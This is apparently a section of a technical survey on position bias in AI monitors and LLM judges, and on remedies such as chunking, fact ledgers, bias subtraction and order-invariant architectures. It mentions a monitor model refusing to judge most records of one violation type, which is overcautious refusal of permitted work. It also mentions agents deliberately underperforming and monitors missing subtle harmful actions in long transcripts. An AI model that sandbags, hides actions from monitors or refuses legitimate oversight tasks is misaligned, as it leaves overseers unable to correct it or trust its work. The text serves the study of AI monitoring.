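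Placing an event where it could really have happened is hard, because an agent cannot send a file before finding it. *Paranoid Monitors* handled this well by mapping which steps of an agent's task depended on earlier ones and reordering steps only within those limits. It then placed events at the beginning, middle and end of records in six ranges of length, with 20 records for each combination of length and position. Each record also had a matching harmless version. Human reviewers checked a sample to confirm that the changes had not altered which records were safe.

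### Checking more often, reminding and retraining

Monitors that read long records fail mostly by missing events, and swapping the order does little to prevent this. Martin and Roger tried three other remedies on the long coding transcripts in which their monitors had missed harmful actions.

The first remedy was to run the monitor at many points during the session, each time on everything up to that point. An action in the middle of the full transcript is then near the end of at least one input, where monitors detect it more easily. Detection improved as the checks became more frequent, but frequent checks can take a lot of computation. Unless the system can reuse its earlier computation, checking an 800,000-token session at 100 evenly spaced points means reading about 40 million tokens, 50 times as many as a single reading. Each additional check could also raise a false alarm.

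They also inserted a reminder to look for harmful actions after each of the agent's tool calls. This helped the monitors catch obvious attacks, but not subtle ones with 300,000 tokens of harmless activity on each side. A reminder can make a monitor look again at a recent line, but the monitor still has to recognise what is wrong with it.

Finally, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on records of up to 65,000 tokens. Training on real transcripts with invented one-line attacks made the model much better at finding similar one-line attacks, but its improvement on the subtle attacks was not statistically significant. A second version, trained to find violations of a spending policy in made-up company logs, improved slightly on the obvious attacks and got worse on the subtle ones. Adding more varied logs did not solve the problem. The model may have learned to recognize out-of-place commands more than it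 learned to read long records.

### Dividing the record into pieces

Chunking means splitting a record into pieces and judging each one separately. No event is then far from the end of the monitor's input, and each event makes up a larger share of it. Like repeated checks, chunking is meant to keep the monitor from missing evidence.

A small trial used GPT-4.1 mini to check 553 transcripts, 293 of them harmless, for agents that deliberately performed below their ability. The transcripts were up to 150,000 tokens long. One monitor read each transcript whole. The other read it in pieces of 20 messages and gave the transcript the highest score of any piece. In three categories of this behaviour, reading in pieces caught about 93%, 86% and 45% of the cases that the whole-transcript monitor missed. In two other categories, neither method caught any of the 70 cases, so length was probably not the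 problem there.

Taking the highest score is risky because one mistaken piece is enough to flag a harmless session. If each piece has a 1% false-alarm rate and the errors are independent, the rate for a session of 50 pieces is

1 − 0.99^50 = 0.39,

or about 39%. To keep the rate for the whole session at 2%, the rate for each piece would have to be about 0.04%. Real errors tend to occur together, since a monitor that misreads a routine command in one piece may misread it in all of them, so the actual rate would probably lie between 1% and 39%.

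The trial produced no false alarms among its 293 harmless transcripts, but the true rate could be as high as about 1% per transcript. Longer sessions have more pieces, so their rate could be higher. Developers therefore need to set the threshold using whole sessions of realistic length, not individual pieces.

Chunking also separates evidence that matters only in combination, such as the dairy allergy and the milk-based drink in the food-ordering example. Overlapping pieces help only when the relevant turns are close together. A monitor could also read the whole record, but that reading would bring back the problem that chunking is meant to avoid.

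### Extracting the facts first

*Paranoid Monitors* tests a way to shorten the record without cutting it into isolated pieces. One model reads the whole record and extracts a ledger, a structured list of the relevant facts, without saying whether anything is wrong. A second model receives only the ledger and gives a suspicion score from 1 to 5.

The main measure was the average score of harmful records minus that of matching harmless ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and records of more than 50,000 tokens, this gap was about 0 for an ordinary monitor, so its scores did not distinguish the two kinds of record. With the ledger, the gap was more than 1.5 points for most types of violation. Of the seven Claude models tested, the weakest, Claude Haiku 3.5, gained little from the ledger on the harder types.

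Part of this improvement may come from better instructions. The first model's prompt was written for the type of violation in the record, whereas the ordinary monitor was told only to look for suspicious behaviour. A fairer comparison would give the ordinary monitor the same guidance. On one type of violation, Claude Haiku 4.5 as an ordinary monitor refused to judge at least 80% of the records, apparently because it treated the task as a request to help with wrongdoing. The neutral wording of the extraction step avoided these refusals, a benefit unrelated to position.

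A gap in average scores does not show how many harmful records a monitor would catch at an acceptable false-alarm rate, because the gap could come from a few records with very high scores. Neutral wording also has a drawback, since the second model sometimes missed a harmful pattern in a plain list of facts.

The ledger could help with two of the three position failures. The second model is less likely to miss an entry in a short list, and there is less text that could distort the weight it gives each entry. But the first model still reads the full record, and the second model can't recover an entry that the first one overlooks. A short ledger also makes counterbalancing practical. If every entry has a timestamp, the second model can judge the list in several orders with a small fraction of the compute needed to reread the log.

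### Subtracting a measured bias

Swapping measures position bias anew for every pair. An alternative is to estimate a judge's bias once and subtract it. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, assume that the log-odds of a judge preferring answer A to answer B are

score of A − score of B + b

when A comes first, and the same with −b when A comes second. The constant b is the judge's position bias, positive if it favours the first answer.

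Suppose a judge prefers A 95% of the time when A comes first and 40% when it comes second. In decibans, these rates are +12.8 and −1.8. The position bias is half the difference, or 7.3 decibans. The average is 5.5 decibans, so without the bias the judge would prefer A about 78% of the time. Averaging the two percentages instead gives 67.5%, which understates the preference. Cai and colleagues show that this distortion matters when a judge ranks many systems, because averaged percentages generally do not fit any single set of scores.

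The method does not need both orders of every pair. Suppose a judge compares A with B, B with C, and A with C, and the answer named first always comes first. Adding the first two log-odds and subtracting the third gives

(A − B + b) + (B − C + b) − (A − C + b) = b.

The scores cancel after three comparisons instead of six, leaving the bias. In practice, a researcher needs many comparisons because a single verdict is not enough to estimate a probability. Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 models in both orders.

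*BayesJudge* (2026) estimates a similar constant from pairs of summaries shown in both orders. Among the pairs it classed as biased, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second summary both times in 794 of 908, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 273 of 329. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was much more balanced, favoring the second position in 68 of 142 pairs and the first in 38. Claude Haiku 4.5 therefore has a clear bias to subtract, but the correction would do very little for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

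Subtraction corrects only a judge's preference for a position in a list. It also requires each judge's bias to be constant, but the direction of the bias changed with the quality of the options in the colour experiment and with the article's place in the science summaries. A correction estimated in one setting can therefore worsen judgments in another, so developers would have to measure the bias again whenever the prompt or the material changes.

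### Training for consistent verdicts

Developers can train the judge to give the same verdict in both orders instead of correcting its verdicts afterwards. Whitehouse and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 22,000 pairs of answers with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. In the basic version, the judge received a reward for each correct verdict. In another, it received the reward only if it was right in both orders. They also trained a judge to score each answer separately, so that the other answer could not influence the score. The table shows the results on the pairs with known correct answers.

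| Judge | Right, average of the two orders | Right in both orders | Winner changed with the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.4% | 30.2% | 44.1% |
| Trained on one random order of each pair | 58.0% | 38.3% | 36.7% |
| Trained on both orders | 58.8% | 39.1% | 36.8% |
| Rewarded only if right in both orders | 58.3% | 43.9% | 28.7% |
| Trained to score each answer alone | Does not apply | 53.8% | None, but 9.4% ties |

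Rewarding the judge for consistency made its verdicts more consistent, but showing it both orders during training instead of one did not do so by itself. The three trained judges that compared pairs had almost the same average accuracy, so the reward did not make the verdicts more accurate.

The judge that scored each answer separately does much better in the third column partly because of how that column is measured. If a coin toss settled its ties, it would be right about 58.5% of the time, the same as the others. It gave the wrong answer a higher score in about 37% of pairs, while the judge with the consistency reward chose the wrong answer in both orders in about 27%. Scoring answers separately turned many visible reversals into consistent mistakes, which a user could no longer find by checking for disagreement.

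Scoring each option separately prevents a judge from favouring an option for its position, because the judge sees only one at a time. The order of the evidence within an option can still affect its score. When models rated Asch's trait lists separately, the order of the traits still affected their ratings.

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) also trained a judge with the answers in random order, and the judge's results stayed stable when the order changed. Another trained judge, RRM-7B, scored 75.8% on a test of instruction-following with the answers in one order, but 46.2 points lower in another. The lower score, about 30%, is well below the 50% expected from guessing, and a developer who tested only the first order would have missed this weakness.

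A more ambitious remedy is to train a model to restore scrambled input to a standard order internally. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) proves that a transformer made only of attention layers with a causal mask cannot learn to do this, because the mask prevents earlier tokens from receiving information from later ones. The proof covers only this simplified model and does not rule out other ways to make verdicts consistent.

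### Models that ignore the order of items

Changing a model's architecture can remove the order effect by design. Wang, Zhang and colleagues took this approach with documents in 2024. *Set-LLM* (2025) changes the attention mask and the position encoding so that a model treats a list of options as an unordered set. Its accuracy did not fall when testers chose the least favourable order, and it needed only one run, whereas voting over all orderings of k options needs k! runs.

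Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026), in *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, first tested which parts of the architecture cause order sensitivity. They gave LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads images and text, 75 four-option questions with the options in all 24 orders. The model gave the same answer in every order on 49% of the questions. This fell to 20% when they only made the model treat each option as though it always had the same position, and to 27% when they only fixed which options could attend to which. It rose to 96% when they did both. Removing only one source of order information seems to have disrupted the model more than leaving both in place.

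In this design, every item, such as an option or an image, starts at the same position number, and tokens in one item cannot attend to tokens in another. The question at the end can attend to all the items. The order of the items therefore doesn't affect the calculation, although the order of words within an item still does.

LLaVA still changed some answers, because computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. It gave the same answer in every order on 93% of the questions with ordinary 16-bit numbers, and on 100% with 32-bit numbers.

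The change can make a model less accurate, because the model was trained to read items in sequence. Cheng and colleagues therefore trained small additions to its attention layers on about 1,600 questions, using the original model's answers as the target. The share of questions answered the same way in every order rose from 73.2% to 98.2%, averaged over three models and eight kinds of task. The table compares accuracy with that of a majority vote over all orders.

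| Model | Original, average over orders | Majority vote | New design with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 57.1% | 56.9% | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 66.4% | 67.2% | 72.4% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 66.3% | 65.8% | 69.7% |

The vote needed 2 to 24 runs per question, while the new design needed one. The vote used the original models, so the extra training may explain part of the higher accuracy of the Qwen and InternVL models.

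Stopping items from attending to each other is a serious restriction for some tasks. When the items were an image and a question about it, blocking attention between them without extra training lowered average accuracy by 7 to 23 points. Letting them attend to each other in both directions recovered much of the loss in most cases. A monitor would probably need this two-way attention, because files in an investigation can also depend on each other, for example when one corrects an alert in another.

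In principle, an architecture like this addresses all three failures, because it treats the first, middle and last items alike whether the model has to find, weigh or choose them. It does not reduce the effect of position within an item, so a single log of 800,000 tokens would be as hard to read as before. It also requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial models do not have. Cheng and colleagues tested small models on options, images and worked examples. The benefit for a monitor that reads many separate files has not yet been measured.
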